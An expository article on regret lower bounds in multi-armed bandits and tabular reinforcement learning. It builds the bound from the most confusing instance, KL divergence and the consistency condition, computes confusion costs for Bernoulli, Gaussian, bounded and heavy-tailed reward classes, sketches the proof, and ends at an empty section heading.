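# Most confusing instances and regret lower bounds in multi-armed bandits and tabular reinforcement learning

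## Background: bandits, regret and the instance an algorithm cannot rule out

In a multi-armed bandit, a learner repeatedly chooses from a fixed set of options, each of which gives a random reward from an unknown distribution. The learner sees only the reward of the option it chose. Regret is the reward the learner loses by not knowing the best option from the start. A regret lower bound is a theorem that no algorithm in a given class can have less than a certain amount of regret. The sharpest lower bounds for bandits are based on the most confusing instance, which is, among problems with a different best option, the one statistically closest to the true problem. The same construction carries over to reinforcement learning, where the learner's choices also affect the situation it faces next. Reinforcement learning is "tabular" when there are finitely many situations and actions, few enough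 to keep a separate estimate for each combination.

Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, explain the name "multi-armed bandit" by imagining a slot machine with several arms. The ordinary machine has one arm and is called a bandit because it reliably takes the player's money. They thought clinical trials were a worthier setting, where each patient in a long sequence receives one of several treatments of unknown efficacy, and each choice can draw on the results of all the earlier ones.

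### The bandit problem and its regret

In a stochastic bandit, each option, or arm, has its own fixed reward law. Each choice of an arm, or pull, produces an independent reward from that arm's law. The horizon T is the total number of pulls. An instance is one fully specified problem, given here by the reward law of every arm. The class is the set of instances the algorithm must handle, and it reflects the designer's assumptions, for example that every reward is either 0 or 1.

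The gap of arm a, written Δₐ, is the best arm's mean reward minus the mean reward of arm a. It is the expected loss from one pull. If Nₐ(T) is the number of pulls of arm a up to the horizon, the expected regret is

R(T) = Σₐ Δₐ · E[Nₐ(T)].

The derivation in *Explore First, Exploit Next* (Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz, 2018) uses the fact that, once the algorithm has picked an arm, the expected reward is that arm's mean, whatever happened before. Each pull of arm a therefore adds Δₐ to the regret on average, so a lower bound on regret follows from a lower bound on the number of times an algorithm must pull each bad arm.

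The running example has three Bernoulli arms, which give a reward of 1 with a fixed probability and 0 otherwise. Their means are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, so the gaps are 0, 0.1 and 0.3. A learner that picks arms uniformly at random for 1,000 rounds pulls each about 333 times and has an expected regret of about 33 + 100 = 133, while perfect play has an expected reward of 600. A pull of the 0.3 arm adds three times as much regret as a pull of the 0.5 arm, but the 0.3 arm takes far fewer pulls to recognise as bad. Comparing these two effects requires a measure of how fast evidence accumulates.

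### KL divergence as evidence per observation

Suppose an observer pulls the arm with mean 0.5 and wants to know whether its mean is 0.5 or 0.6. A reward of 1 changes the log-likelihood ratio of 0.5 to 0.6 by ln(0.5/0.6) = −0.182, which favours 0.6. A reward of 0 changes it by ln(0.5/0.4) = +0.223, which favours 0.5. Both rewards are equally likely because the true mean is 0.5, so the ratio's logarithm increases by 0.0204 per pull on average.

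This average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two laws: the expected log-likelihood ratio per observation when the observations come from the first law. For Bernoulli laws with means p and q it is

kl(p,q) = p ln(p/q) + (1−p) ln((1−p)/(1−q)).

Log-likelihood ratios of independent observations add up. When each arm is compared with an arm of mean 0.6, the expected total reaches ln 100, about 4.6, after about 226 pulls of the 0.5 arm or about 25 pulls of the 0.3 arm.

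The order of the two arguments of kl matters. If a coin is fair and the alternative hypothesis is that it always lands heads, the first tail rules out that hypothesis, and kl(0.5, 1) is infinite. If the coin does always land heads, each toss adds only kl(1, 0.5) = ln 2, about 0.69, to the log-likelihood ratio against the hypothesis that it is fair.

The same accounting works for a whole run of an algorithm. Let νₐ be the law of arm a in the true instance and ν′ₐ its law in some other instance. The expected log-likelihood ratio between the two instances after T rounds is

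Σₐ E[Nₐ(T)] · KL(νₐ, ν′ₐ),

an identity that the Inria researcher Odalric-Ambrym Maillard, in *Regret minimization in Average Reward Reinforcement Learning*, a set of course slides, takes as the starting point for lower bounds. An arm with the same law in both instances contributes nothing to the sum, however often the algorithm pulls it.

### Why the bound covers only consistent algorithms

An algorithm that always pulls the first arm has zero regret on the running example, because the first arm happens to be the best. Therefore, no positive lower bound for this instance can hold for every algorithm. But if the order of the three means is reversed, the same algorithm has regret 0.3 in every round.

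One response is to look only at the worst instance. Consider bandits with K ≥ 2 arms and rewards between 0 and 1. A classical result, which Garivier and colleagues re-derive, shows that for every algorithm and every horizon T, some instance has regret of at least min(T, √(KT))/20. But the proof picks an instance tuned to the horizon, with arms whose means are so close that T pulls barely separate them, and the result gives no information about an instance like (0.6, 0.5, 0.3).

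A lower bound for each instance separately must exclude algorithms that do well on one instance by risking high regret on others. The usual condition is consistency, which requires that an algorithm's regret on every instance of a class grow more slowly than every positive power of T. For a bandit with finitely many arms, this is equivalent to E[Nₐ(T)]/T^α tending to zero on every instance, for every suboptimal arm a and every α > 0. Consistency allows regret of order log T but not of order √T.

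The condition just given is now called consistency. Lai and Robbins also impose it, but they use "consistent" for the weaker property that the average reward per pull converges to the best mean. Their example is an early two-arm rule of Robbins's, which pulls each arm at increasingly sparse times fixed in advance and otherwise pulls the arm with the better average so far. If the forced times are the perfect squares for one arm and the squares plus one for the other, the rule makes about √T forced pulls of the worse arm. Its average reward still converges to the best mean, but the rule is not consistent in the modern sense. Other authors call the stronger condition "uniformly fast convergent".

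Garivier and colleagues call the consistency condition classical but quite strong. *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Boone and Maillard, 2025) points to earlier work showing that one can hardly weaken the condition without also weakening the bound. Consistency constrains an algorithm only in the limit. An algorithm that pulls the first arm for a million rounds and only then begins to learn can still be consistent, so a bound that assumes only consistency cannot constrain what happens in those rounds.

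### The instance that good play cannot exclude

Suppose a consistent algorithm runs on the example and has already pulled the 0.6 arm thousands of times. Consider a rival instance with means 0.6, 0.61 and 0.3. The 0.6 and 0.3 arms have the same laws in both instances, so only the middle arm's term in the sum above is nonzero. However many times the algorithm pulls the best arm, it can exclude the rival only by pulling the middle arm, which adds 0.1 to its expected regret each time.

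The algorithm cannot skip these pulls either, because the rival instance belongs to the class and consistency applies there too. A rule that drops the middle arm for good if it gives at most 10 rewards in its first 20 pulls looks sensible on the true instance. On the rival instance, where the arm has mean 0.61, this happens about one time in five, and after that the regret grows by at least 0.01 per round. The rule's expected regret there is therefore proportional to T. To avoid this, an algorithm must keep returning to the middle arm as the horizon grows, so that the chance of a lasting mistake shrinks about as fast as the resulting regret increases. The chance of misleading data falls exponentially in the evidence collected, so the required evidence grows like log T.

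A confusing instance is an instance of the class that agrees with the true one on every decision that optimal play uses, but has a different optimal decision. It must agree on the best arm because a good algorithm pulls that arm in nearly every round and can detect a change there without any regret. For example, lowering the first arm's mean from 0.6 to 0.49 would make the middle arm, with mean 0.5, the best, but the algorithm would rule this out just by pulling the first arm. The most confusing instance is the confusing instance closest to the true one in KL divergence. Often it exists only as a limit. Here, the middle arm's mean can be any number above 0.6, and there is no smallest such number. The KL divergence at that limit is the arm's confusion cost, and the lower the cost, the more pulls the arm requires.

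### Adding states

A Markov decision process extends the bandit by giving the learner a state, which describes its current situation. In each state the learner chooses an action, receives a random reward and moves to a random next state. The distributions of the reward and next state depend only on the current state and action. A bandit is the special case with a single state. An instance now consists of a reward distribution and a transition distribution for every state-action pair. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or probabilities over actions, to every state. A policy's average reward is its long-run reward per step, and regret after T steps is T times the best average reward minus the total reward the learner collects.

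Boone and Maillard give an example with ten states arranged in two loops of five. The average reward per step is 2 on the inner loop and 1 on the outer loop, and every reward is noisy. In the confusing instance, the outer loop's average reward is 2.1. A learner that stays on the inner loop receives data with the same distribution in both instances, just as a learner that only pulls the 0.6 arm does.

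Formally, a confusing instance must meet three conditions. It must match the true instance on every state-action pair that some optimal policy keeps visiting, and it must share no optimal policy with the true instance. It must also allow every reward and transition that can occur in the true instance, since otherwise a single observation might rule it out, just as one tail rules out a coin that always lands heads. Exploration is harder than in a bandit because a learner on the inner loop must travel to the outer loop before it can sample a pair there, and any regret it incurs on the way also counts.

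### From Lai and Robbins to a design principle

In 1985, Lai and Robbins credited Reimnitz with an earlier rule that achieves logarithmic regret for two Bernoulli arms. They then found the smallest possible constant in front of log T for reward laws with one unknown parameter. They proved that the regret of a consistent algorithm, divided by log T, is in the limit at least the sum over suboptimal arms of the gap divided by a KL divergence. They also constructed algorithms that attain this value, using upper confidence bounds on each arm's mean.

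In *Optimal Adaptive Policies for Sequential Allocation Problems*, Burnetas and Katehakis (1996) extended the theory to richer families of reward distributions, including arbitrary discrete distributions with finite support. Their policies compute a numerical index for each arm by solving an optimisation problem derived from the lower bound. Burnetas and Katehakis could not verify one of their assumptions for normal rewards with unknown mean and variance, and left the question open.

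Agrawal and colleagues had already extended the bound to Markov decision processes in 1988 by treating every policy as an arm. Boone and Maillard observe that the number of policies makes the initial phase of such an algorithm enormous. Ten states with four actions each give more than a million deterministic policies. *Optimal Adaptive Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Burnetas and Katehakis, 1997) instead works with individual state-action pairs, for finite processes with irreducible transitions, where every state remains reachable from every other. *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Choice of Control Laws in Controlled Markov-Chains* (Graves and Lai, 1997) treats general state spaces in which one unknown parameter governs all the transitions. Its rule chooses from a finite set of policies and uses an optimal one in all but about log n of the first n steps. Because the policies share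 a parameter, observations under one policy can give information about another, unlike with independent arms.

The work above uses the confusing instance mainly in proofs. Honda and Takemura (2010) made it part of an algorithm. Their Minimum Empirical Divergence method uses the data to estimate the divergence between each arm's distribution and the nearest one that would make the arm best, and it is less likely to choose an arm as the evidence against it grows. *Foundations of RL*, a research proposal (Maillard, 2025), presents this as a general alternative to the two standard approaches, optimism (acting as though the most favourable plausible instance were true) and Bayesian sampling. It is closer to hypothesis testing. For each challenger to the current best action, the learner finds the nearest instance in which the challenger wins and measures how strongly the data rule it out.

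It is much less clear whether the principle works outside small problems. Radji and Maillard (2025), in *The Confusing Instance Principle for Online Linear Quadratic Control*, apply it to a system with continuous states, linear dynamics and quadratic costs. Finding the most confusing instance is NP-hard in general, so they search among small perturbations of the estimated system. They measure closeness along the trajectories of the current best controller rather than by pulls of a challenger. Their algorithm is competitive on control benchmarks, but they had no matching lower bound for continuous problems, so their results cannot show optimality in Lai and Robbins's sense.

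A companion paper, *How Hard Is It to Confuse a World Model?* (Radji and Maillard, 2025), tests the idea on neural networks that have learned to simulate a maze. The search alters the simulator until it makes a worse policy appear better, mostly by letting the simulated agent pass through a wall. It first succeeded after 165 optimisation steps on a simulator trained for 100 epochs, and after 1,506 steps on one trained for 500. This fits the expectation that a better model is harder to confuse, but the number of gradient steps measures statistical distance only indirectly, and the search is not guaranteed to find the closest instance. The paper leaves open how an exploring agent would use the result.

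## Finding the closest confusing instance for a single arm

In an ordinary bandit, the class allows any combination of reward laws across arms, so the search for the most confusing instance splits into one search per suboptimal arm. In the running example, a confusing instance for the middle arm, which has mean 0.5, must make that arm better than the best arm while leaving the best arm's law unchanged. Changing the 0.3 arm as well would add a term to the expected log-likelihood ratio without helping the middle arm overtake the best one, so the closest confusing instance changes only the middle arm. Instances that change several arms at once matter only when the class restricts which reward laws can occur together.

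Maillard gives the procedure in this form: keep the optimal arm's law, raise the chosen arm's mean above the best mean, and look for the smallest KL divergence that achieves this. For an arm with law ν and a threshold x, the confusion cost is

K(ν, x) = inf { KL(ν, ν′) : ν′ in the class, mean of ν′ > x }.

The threshold is the best arm's mean, here 0.6. Much of the literature writes K_inf for K, the cost per pull. Maillard uses "confusion cost" for the total over a run, which is K times the expected number of pulls of the arm. K is easier to work with because it does not depend on the algorithm.

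The definition uses an infimum because there may be no closest law, as with the middle arm. Rivals with means of 0.61 and 0.601 have divergences of about 0.0248 and 0.0208, and as the mean falls toward 0.6, the divergence approaches kl(0.5, 0.6) without reaching it. The lack of a closest law is usually harmless. *An Asymptotically Optimal Policy for Finite Support Models in the Multiarmed Bandit* (Honda and Takemura, 2009) shows that for finitely many reward values in a known interval, allowing the rival's mean to equal the threshold leaves the infimum unchanged, provided the threshold is below the top of the interval. A closest law then exists and can be computed.

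### Classes with one law for each mean

For Bernoulli arms the minimisation is trivial. The mean determines the distribution, and kl(p, q) increases as q moves up from p, so the closest confusing distribution has its mean at the threshold. The divergence is kl(0.5, 0.6) ≈ 0.0204 for the middle arm and kl(0.3, 0.6) ≈ 0.184 for the worst arm, which is about nine times as large for a gap three times as large.

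Garivier and colleagues give the same rule for regular one-parameter exponential families, which include the Bernoulli, Poisson and known-variance Gaussian families. The required divergence is the divergence from the arm's law to the law in the same family whose mean equals the threshold x. For a Poisson arm with mean μ, it is μ ln(μ/x) + x − μ.

The Gaussian case gives the simplest formula. Let the variance be σ² and the gap Δ. The log-likelihood ratio of a reward X is [(X − x)² − (X − μ)²]/(2σ²). Under the true law, (X − x)² averages σ² + Δ² and (X − μ)² averages σ², so

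K = Δ²/(2σ²).

Halving the gap or doubling the standard deviation divides the KL divergence by four. This formula assumes that the variance is known. If the class contains Gaussian distributions of every variance, the alternative can also have a wider spread, which makes the observed rewards less surprising under its higher mean. The variance that minimises the divergence is σ² + Δ², which gives ½ ln(1 + Δ²/σ²). For the same arm with a gap of three standard deviations, the divergence is 4.5 if the variance is known and 1.15 if it is not.

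### What the squared gap misses

For Bernoulli laws, twice the squared gap is only a lower bound on the divergence, by Pinsker's inequality kl(p, q) ≥ 2(q − p)². The bound is close for the middle arm, where it gives 0.02 and the divergence is 0.0204. It is much looser for rare events. If one advertisement gets a click from 1% of viewers and the best one from 10%, then kl(0.01, 0.1) ≈ 0.071, while twice the squared gap is only 0.016.

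The Gaussian formula gives the same factor of 2 as Pinsker's inequality when the variance is 1/4, the largest possible for a reward between 0 and 1. At a click rate of 1%, the variance is only about 0.01. Nearly all rewards are 0, so evidence against an alternative rate of 10% accumulates quickly. A learner that measures this evidence by the squared gap collects more than four times the data it needs to rule out the 10% rate.

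### All reward laws between 0 and 1

Many rewards are neither binary nor Gaussian, and a designer may know only that they lie between 0 and 1. There are then infinitely many laws for each mean, and finding the closest one looks like a hard problem. Honda and Takemura reduced it to a search over a single number. They scale rewards to lie between −1 and 0. Shifted to the interval from 0 to 1, their formula for a law ν with mean below x, where x < 1, is

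K(ν, x) = max over 0 ≤ λ ≤ 1/(1−x) of E[ln(1 − λ(X − x))],

where X is a reward drawn from ν. They proved it with Lagrange multipliers for laws with finitely many reward values. Garivier, Hadiji and colleagues (2018), in *KL-UCB-switch*, work with the corresponding formula for every law on the interval.

A short argument shows where the formula comes from. Fix a λ in the allowed range, write w(X) = 1 − λ(X − x), and take any rival ν′ with mean at least x. Since no reward exceeds 1, w is never negative. Since the rival's mean is at least x, the average of w under ν′ is at most 1. Now

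E[ln w(X)] − KL(ν, ν′) = E[ln( w(X) · ν′(X)/ν(X) )].

The logarithm is concave, so by Jensen's inequality the right-hand side is at most the logarithm of E[w(X) · ν′(X)/ν(X)]. That expectation is at most the average of w under ν′, which is at most 1, so its logarithm is at most 0. Therefore, for any λ, E[ln w(X)] is a lower bound on the divergence of every rival.

The best of these bounds is exact, because one rival attains it. This rival gives each reward y its true probability divided by w(y), which makes rewards above the threshold more likely and rewards below it less likely. If the maximising λ lies inside its range, the derivative of E[ln w(X)] is zero there, so E[(X − x)/w(X)] = 0. Hence the new probabilities add up to 1 and the rival's mean is x. Its divergence from ν is E[ln w(X)], which equals the bound. If the maximum is at the upper end, λ = 1/(1−x), the new probabilities may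 add up to less than 1. The rival then puts the missing probability on the reward 1, and its mean is again x.

For a Bernoulli arm, the formula returns kl(p, x). For an arm that always pays 0.5, with x = 0.6, the expression to maximise is ln(1 + 0.1λ). It increases with λ, so the maximum is at the limit λ = 2.5 and equals ln(1.25) ≈ 0.223, about eleven times the value for a Bernoulli arm with the same mean. The closest rival pays 0.5 with probability 0.8 and 1 with probability 0.2. After 20 pulls that all pay 0.5, the probability of the data under this rival is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%, whereas 20 tosses of a fair coin barely distinguish it from a coin with mean 0.6.

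The table applies the formula to four arms with mean 0.5 and a threshold of 0.6.

| Arm's rewards | Variance | Closest rival with mean 0.6 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1, equally likely | 0.25 | 0 with probability 0.4, 1 with 0.6 | 0.020 |
| 0, 0.5 or 1, equally likely | 0.167 | 0 with probability 0.243, 0.5 with 0.314, 1 with 0.443 | 0.030 |
| 0.4 or 0.6, equally likely | 0.01 | 0.4 with probability 1/3, 0.6 with 1/2, 1 with 1/6 | 0.203 |
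| always 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 with probability 0.8, 1 with 0.2 | 0.223 |

The first and last rows are the extremes for this mean. Tossing a coin that lands heads with probability equal to the reward turns any reward between 0 and 1 into a binary one. This conversion keeps the mean and cannot increase the KL divergence, so the minimum KL divergence from any law with mean m to a confusing law is at least kl(m, x). By concavity of the logarithm in the formula, this minimum is at most ln((1−m)/(1−x)), the value for the constant law. For Bernoulli arms, the minimum is the same whether the class contains only Bernoulli laws or all laws on [0, 1]. The values 0.0204 and 0.184 in the running example therefore stay the same if the designer assumes only that rewards lie between 0 and 1.

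The Gaussian formula is a poor approximation in the third row. With a variance of 0.01, it would predict a divergence of 0.5. The actual divergence is much smaller because a confusing distribution can leave most of the original nearly intact and add an occasional large reward that the arm has never produced, instead of shifting the whole distribution upwards.

Honda and Takemura also show that the closest confusing distribution can always be restricted to the arm's own reward values and the top of the interval. Any probability placed elsewhere can be moved to the top, which raises the mean and does not increase the divergence. Knowing in advance exactly which rewards are possible therefore does not change the minimum divergence, as long as the top value is among them. The bottom of the interval does not appear in the formula.

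The minimum divergence is easy to compute because the function of λ is concave and has a single peak. Honda and Takemura use Newton's method, with bisection when a Newton step falls outside the current bounds. The maximising λ is also the rate at which the minimum divergence grows with the threshold. This rate is about 0.42 for the fair coin and 2.5 for the constant arm, so overestimating the best mean by 0.01 adds roughly 0.004 to the coin's minimum divergence and 0.025 to the constant arm's.

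### Why the true law comes first

The true distribution ν is the first argument of KL(ν, ν′) because the learner's data come from the true arm. The divergence also measures how unlikely rewards from the rival distribution ν′ are to look like rewards from ν. If n rewards come from ν′, the probability that their observed frequencies exactly match ν is at most e^(−n·KL(ν, ν′)), a standard bound that Honda and Takemura use in their analysis. A consistent algorithm must guard against this event.

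Reversing the arguments can change the answer completely. For the advertisement example, kl(0.1, 0.01) is about 0.144, about twice the correct value. For the arm whose reward is always 0.5, the reversed divergence is infinite, because the rival sometimes gives a reward of 1 and the true arm never does. The learner has to keep pulling this arm to make sure that a reward of 1 does not occur, but an infinite divergence would suggest that hardly any pulls are needed.

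Some problems call for the reverse order of arguments. In *Optimal δ-Correct Best-Arm Selection for General Distributions*, Agrawal, Juneja and Glynn (2019) study a learner that stops once it can name the best arm with an error probability of at most δ. The true law comes first in that problem. They point out that the arguments switch places when the number of pulls is fixed in advance and the aim is to minimize the probability of error. The risk there is that the true arms produce data typical of a rival instance.

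Balsubramani (2026), in *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger*, relates the two orders of the KL divergence through the curve c(s) = −ln ∫ ν^s ν′^(1−s). The curve is zero at s = 0, where its slope is KL(ν′, ν), and at s = 1, where its slope is −KL(ν, ν′). For two Gaussian laws with the same variance, the curve is a symmetric parabola, so the two divergences are equal. For click rates of 1% and 10%, the curve is asymmetric and the divergences differ.

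### When the cost is zero or infinite

The rival distribution can always use the largest possible reward, so the smallest KL divergence from the arm to a rival depends heavily on the size of that reward. For the arm whose reward is always 0.5, with rewards known to lie between 0 and M, this divergence is ln((M − 0.5)/(M − 0.6)). It is 0.223 for M = 1, 0.069 for M = 2, 0.011 for M = 10 and 0.001 for M = 100. If the designer knows that rewards are bounded but does not know the bound, M can be arbitrarily large and the infimum of the divergence is zero.

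The same construction works for any arm. Let the alternative distribution follow the true one with probability 1 − ε and give a large reward y with probability ε. Its divergence from the true distribution is at most −ln(1 − ε), which is close to ε, however large y is. With ε = 0.001, a reward of just over 100 raises the middle arm's mean from 0.5 to above 0.6. A smaller ε with a larger y gives the same mean with a smaller divergence. So if the class contains every distribution with a finite mean, K is zero for every arm and every threshold. No closest alternative exists here, even as a limit, because the alternatives converge to the true distribution as ε shrinks, and its mean is too low.

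Agrawal and colleagues prove a version of this for distributions whose rewards have no upper bound. For any such distribution, there is another whose divergence from it is arbitrarily small and whose mean is arbitrarily large. They use this to show that, in classes closed under this kind of change, a learner that must identify the best arm with a guaranteed bound on its error probability needs infinitely many samples on average.

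For regret the consequence is less drastic. Ashutosh, Kagrecha and colleagues (2020), in *Bandit algorithms*, show that the cost is zero in four broad classes:

- all bounded laws, with no known bound
- all sub-Gaussian laws, whose tails are no heavier than those of some Gaussian
- all sub-exponential laws, which allow somewhat heavier tails
- all laws with a finite absolute moment of some order above 1

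In each class, every consistent algorithm has regret that grows faster than log T on every instance with a suboptimal arm. The paper also constructs algorithms with regret of order f(T) log T, where f can grow as slowly as the designer likes. A slower-growing f lowers regret in the long run but can make the algorithm worse at moderate horizons.

The result also limits algorithms that do achieve logarithmic regret, which rely on a number supplied by the designer, such as the range of the rewards or a bound on their spread. An algorithm with logarithmic regret on sub-Gaussian laws of known scale cannot be consistent on all sub-Gaussian laws. If the designer sets the scale too low, the algorithm's regret may grow like a power of T. This matters in practice because designers often estimate these numbers from limited data.

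At the opposite extreme, the class may contain no law with a mean above the threshold. The infimum is then over an empty set and is infinite by convention. This happens when rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best arm always gives a reward of 1. No other arm can beat it, so there is no confusing instance and the lower bound is trivial. It also happens when the designer knows the best mean in advance. If every instance in the class must have a best mean of 0.6, the class excludes any instance in which the middle arm has mean 0.61. Garivier and colleagues cite earlier work showing that regret can then stay bounded as the horizon grows.

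### Heavy-tailed rewards

Financial returns and network delays often have no natural upper bound, and very large values are not rare enough for a sub-Gaussian assumption. To keep the cost above zero, the class has to limit jackpots in some other way. Agrawal, Juneja and Koolen (2021), in *Regret Minimization in Heavy-Tailed Bandits*, assume that every reward law satisfies

E|X|^(1+ε) ≤ B

for known constants ε > 0 and B > 0. Here ε is a fixed exponent and no longer the probability of a jackpot.

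The exponent has to exceed 1. A jackpot of size y needs a probability of about Δ/y to raise the mean by Δ, and it then adds about Δ·y^ε to the moment on the left. This amount grows with y, so the bound B limits the jackpot's size and keeps its probability away from zero. If ε were 0, the jackpot would add about Δ for every y, and the bound would not limit its size.

Suppose again that the arm always pays 0.5 and the threshold is 0.6, and that the designer knows only that E[X²] ≤ 1. The closest rival pays 7 with probability 1/65 and 0.5 otherwise, which gives it a mean of 0.6 and a second moment of 1. The KL divergence from the arm to this rival is ln(65/64) ≈ 0.0155, compared with 0.223 when rewards cannot exceed 1. If the designer knows only that E[X²] ≤ 10, the large reward rises to 97, its probability falls to 1/965, and the divergence drops to about 0.001. Choosing a larger B to be safe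 therefore increases the number of pulls the arm requires, because that number grows as the divergence shrinks.

The general formula resembles the one for bounded rewards, but it has two variables, one for the mean and one for the moment:

K(ν, x) = max over λ₁, λ₂ of E[ln(1 − λ₁(X − x) − λ₂(B − |X|^(1+ε)))].

Both variables must be non-negative, and the expression inside the logarithm must not be negative for any real reward. The formula holds when |x|^(1+ε) < B. To construct the closest rival, we again divide the true probabilities by the expression inside the logarithm, and add at most one reward value that the arm never produces. In the example, that value is 7.

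A closest law exists in this class if its mean is allowed to equal the threshold. The moment bound makes the class compact, so any sequence of ever closer laws has a subsequence that converges to a law in the class. The bound also ensures that the means along this subsequence converge to the mean of the limit, which can fail without it when very large rewards have vanishing probability. The minimum divergence is continuous in x and B, so a small error in either changes it only slightly.

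The 2019 paper on best-arm selection also allows other moment conditions, replacing |X|^(1+ε) with any increasing convex function of |X| that eventually outgrows every multiple of |X|, such as |X| log |X| for large rewards. A drawback of all these conditions is that they measure rewards from zero. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves the gaps unchanged but can change how far each arm's law is from the closest confusing one, or even push the laws out of the class. Agrawal, Juneja and Koolen suggest measuring rewards from each arm's own mean as a natural next problem. Panda and Agrawal (2026), in *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*, still use bounded rewards and a known moment bound as their two main examples of classes in which logarithmic regret is possible.

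## Turning the confusing instance into a lower bound on regret

A consistent algorithm must pull each suboptimal arm about log T times, divided by the arm's confusion cost. To state this exactly, let μ* be the best mean. If the cost of a suboptimal arm a is positive and finite, then

lim inf E[Nₐ(T)] / ln T ≥ 1 / K(νₐ, μ*) as T → ∞.

The lim inf means that the ratio may fall below the right-hand side, but only by an amount that vanishes as T grows.

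A consistent algorithm rarely pulls arm a on the true instance but pulls it nearly always on a confusing instance where that arm is best. The proof bounds how much the data must differ between the two instances for this to be possible. It follows Garivier and colleagues, who use only standard properties of the KL divergence.

### How much the two histories differ

A history is the list of arms pulled and rewards received over T rounds. Its probability on the true instance is a product with two factors per round: the probability that the algorithm picks this arm given the history so far, and the probability of the reward under the arm's law. On the confusing instance, the first factor is the same, because the algorithm sees only the history. These factors therefore cancel in the likelihood ratio, however complicated or randomised the algorithm is. The log-likelihood ratio of the whole history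 is

L = Σₜ ln( ν(Xₜ) / ν′(Xₜ) ),

where Xₜ is the reward in round t, and ν and ν′ are the two laws of the arm pulled in that round.

Once the algorithm has picked arm a, the expected value of that round's term is KL(νₐ, ν′ₐ), whatever happened earlier. Adding up the rounds gives the identity from the background section, known as the divergence decomposition:

E[L] = Σₐ E[Nₐ(T)] · KL(νₐ, ν′ₐ).

The left-hand side is the KL divergence between the two distributions of the history. *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier, 2014) also uses this relation for algorithms that decide from the data when to stop.

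If the confusing instance changes only arm a, a single term remains on the right, so the expected number of pulls of arm a equals the divergence between the histories divided by the divergence per pull. This equality is exact, as Balsubramani stresses, so the rest of the proof only has to lower-bound the divergence between the histories.

### From the history to a single number

The whole history is awkward to work with, but any number calculated from it gives a lower bound on the divergence. For every quantity Z between 0 and 1 that depends only on the history,

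Σₐ E[Nₐ(T)] · KL(νₐ, ν′ₐ) ≥ kl(E[Z], E′[Z]),

where E′ is the expectation on the confusing instance. This is a form of the data-processing inequality: summarising data cannot make two hypotheses easier to tell apart.

The proof is short when Z only records whether some event B happens. Let P and P′ be the probabilities on the two instances. A history with log-likelihood ratio L is e^(−L) times as likely on the confusing instance as on the true one. By Jensen's inequality, P′(B) is therefore at least P(B) · exp(−E[L | B]), which rearranges to

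E[L | B] ≥ ln( P(B) / P′(B) ).

The same inequality holds for the event that B does not happen. Averaging the two, with weights P(B) and 1 − P(B), gives E[L] ≥ kl(P(B), P′(B)).

Garivier and colleagues extend this to a fraction Z by tossing a coin at the end of the run that lands heads with probability Z. The toss adds no evidence about the instance, because the coin's bias depends only on the history. The overall probability of heads is E[Z] on one instance and E′[Z] on the other.

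The inequality rules out some behaviour at a fixed horizon. In the running example, the means are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, and the rival instance raises the middle arm's mean to 0.61. Suppose an algorithm pulled the middle arm 100 times on average in 10,000 rounds on the true instance, and 9,900 times on the rival. If Z is the fraction of rounds spent on that arm, the right-hand side is kl(0.01, 0.99) ≈ 4.50. Each pull contributes about 0.0248 to the left-hand side, so the algorithm would need to average at least 181 pulls on the true instance, which is more than the assumed 100, and no algorithm can have both averages.

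### What consistency requires

In general, let Z be the fraction of rounds in which the algorithm pulls arm a. Write p for its expectation on the true instance and q for its expectation on the confusing instance. (Maillard uses 1 − Z, which gives the same divergence.)

Arm a is suboptimal on the true instance, so consistency makes p tend to 0. On the confusing instance, arm a is the only optimal arm, so consistency keeps the expected number of pulls of the other arms, (1 − q)T, below T^α for any α > 0 once T is large enough. Then 1 − q is at most T^(α−1), and q tends to 1.

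The divergence kl(p, q) contains the term (1 − p) ln(1/(1 − q)), which is at least (1 − p)(1 − α) ln T. The remaining terms cannot lower the total by more than ln 2, the largest possible entropy of a coin toss. Hence

E[Nₐ(T)] · KL(νₐ, ν′ₐ) ≥ (1 − p)(1 − α) ln T − ln 2.

We divide by ln T and let T grow. Both p and (ln 2)/(ln T) vanish, and α can be as small as desired, so the limit of E[Nₐ(T)]/ln T is at least 1/KL(νₐ, ν′ₐ). This holds for every law ν′ₐ in the class with a mean above μ*. The laws with the smallest divergence give the strongest bound, 1/K(νₐ, μ*).

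The logarithm comes from the error probability that consistency allows. On the confusing instance, the algorithm can play arms other than the best one in only about T^α of T rounds, so the probability that it mistakes the best arm for a bad one is at most about T^(α−1). Reducing an error probability to nearly 1/T requires evidence of nearly ln T.

The argument needs consistency only on the confusing instance. If p did not tend to 0 on the true instance, the algorithm would pull arm a in a fixed share of the rounds at arbitrarily large horizons, which is far more than log T. For the bound on a given arm, Lai and Robbins therefore impose their condition only on instances where that arm is the unique best.

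The confusing instance is different for each suboptimal arm, but all the resulting bounds apply to the same algorithm on the same true instance. Multiplying each by the arm's gap and adding them gives

lim inf R(T) / ln T ≥ Σₐ Δₐ / K(νₐ, μ*),

with the sum over suboptimal arms. The right-hand side is the regret constant.

### The running example at 10,000 rounds

For T = 10,000, ln T is about 9.21. Dividing by the confusion costs from the previous section gives the following figures.

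| Arm's mean | Gap | Confusion cost | Pulls | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0204 | 451 | 45 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.184 | 50 | 15 |

The regret constant is 4.90 + 1.63 ≈ 6.53, and the first-order regret is about 60. Choosing arms uniformly at random would give about 1,333. The middle arm accounts for three quarters of the regret even though pulling it loses only a third as much as pulling the worst arm. For Gaussian arms with known variance σ², an arm's contribution to the constant is 2σ²/Δ, so halving a gap doubles the contribution. The two Bernoulli arms follow this pattern closely.

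Because the growth is logarithmic, extending the horizon from 10,000 to 1,000,000 rounds adds only about 30 to the regret figure.

The theorem describes the limit, so it does not guarantee a regret of 60 at T = 10,000, where the terms that vanish in the limit can still be large. A later section measures these terms.

### The original proof and its generalisations

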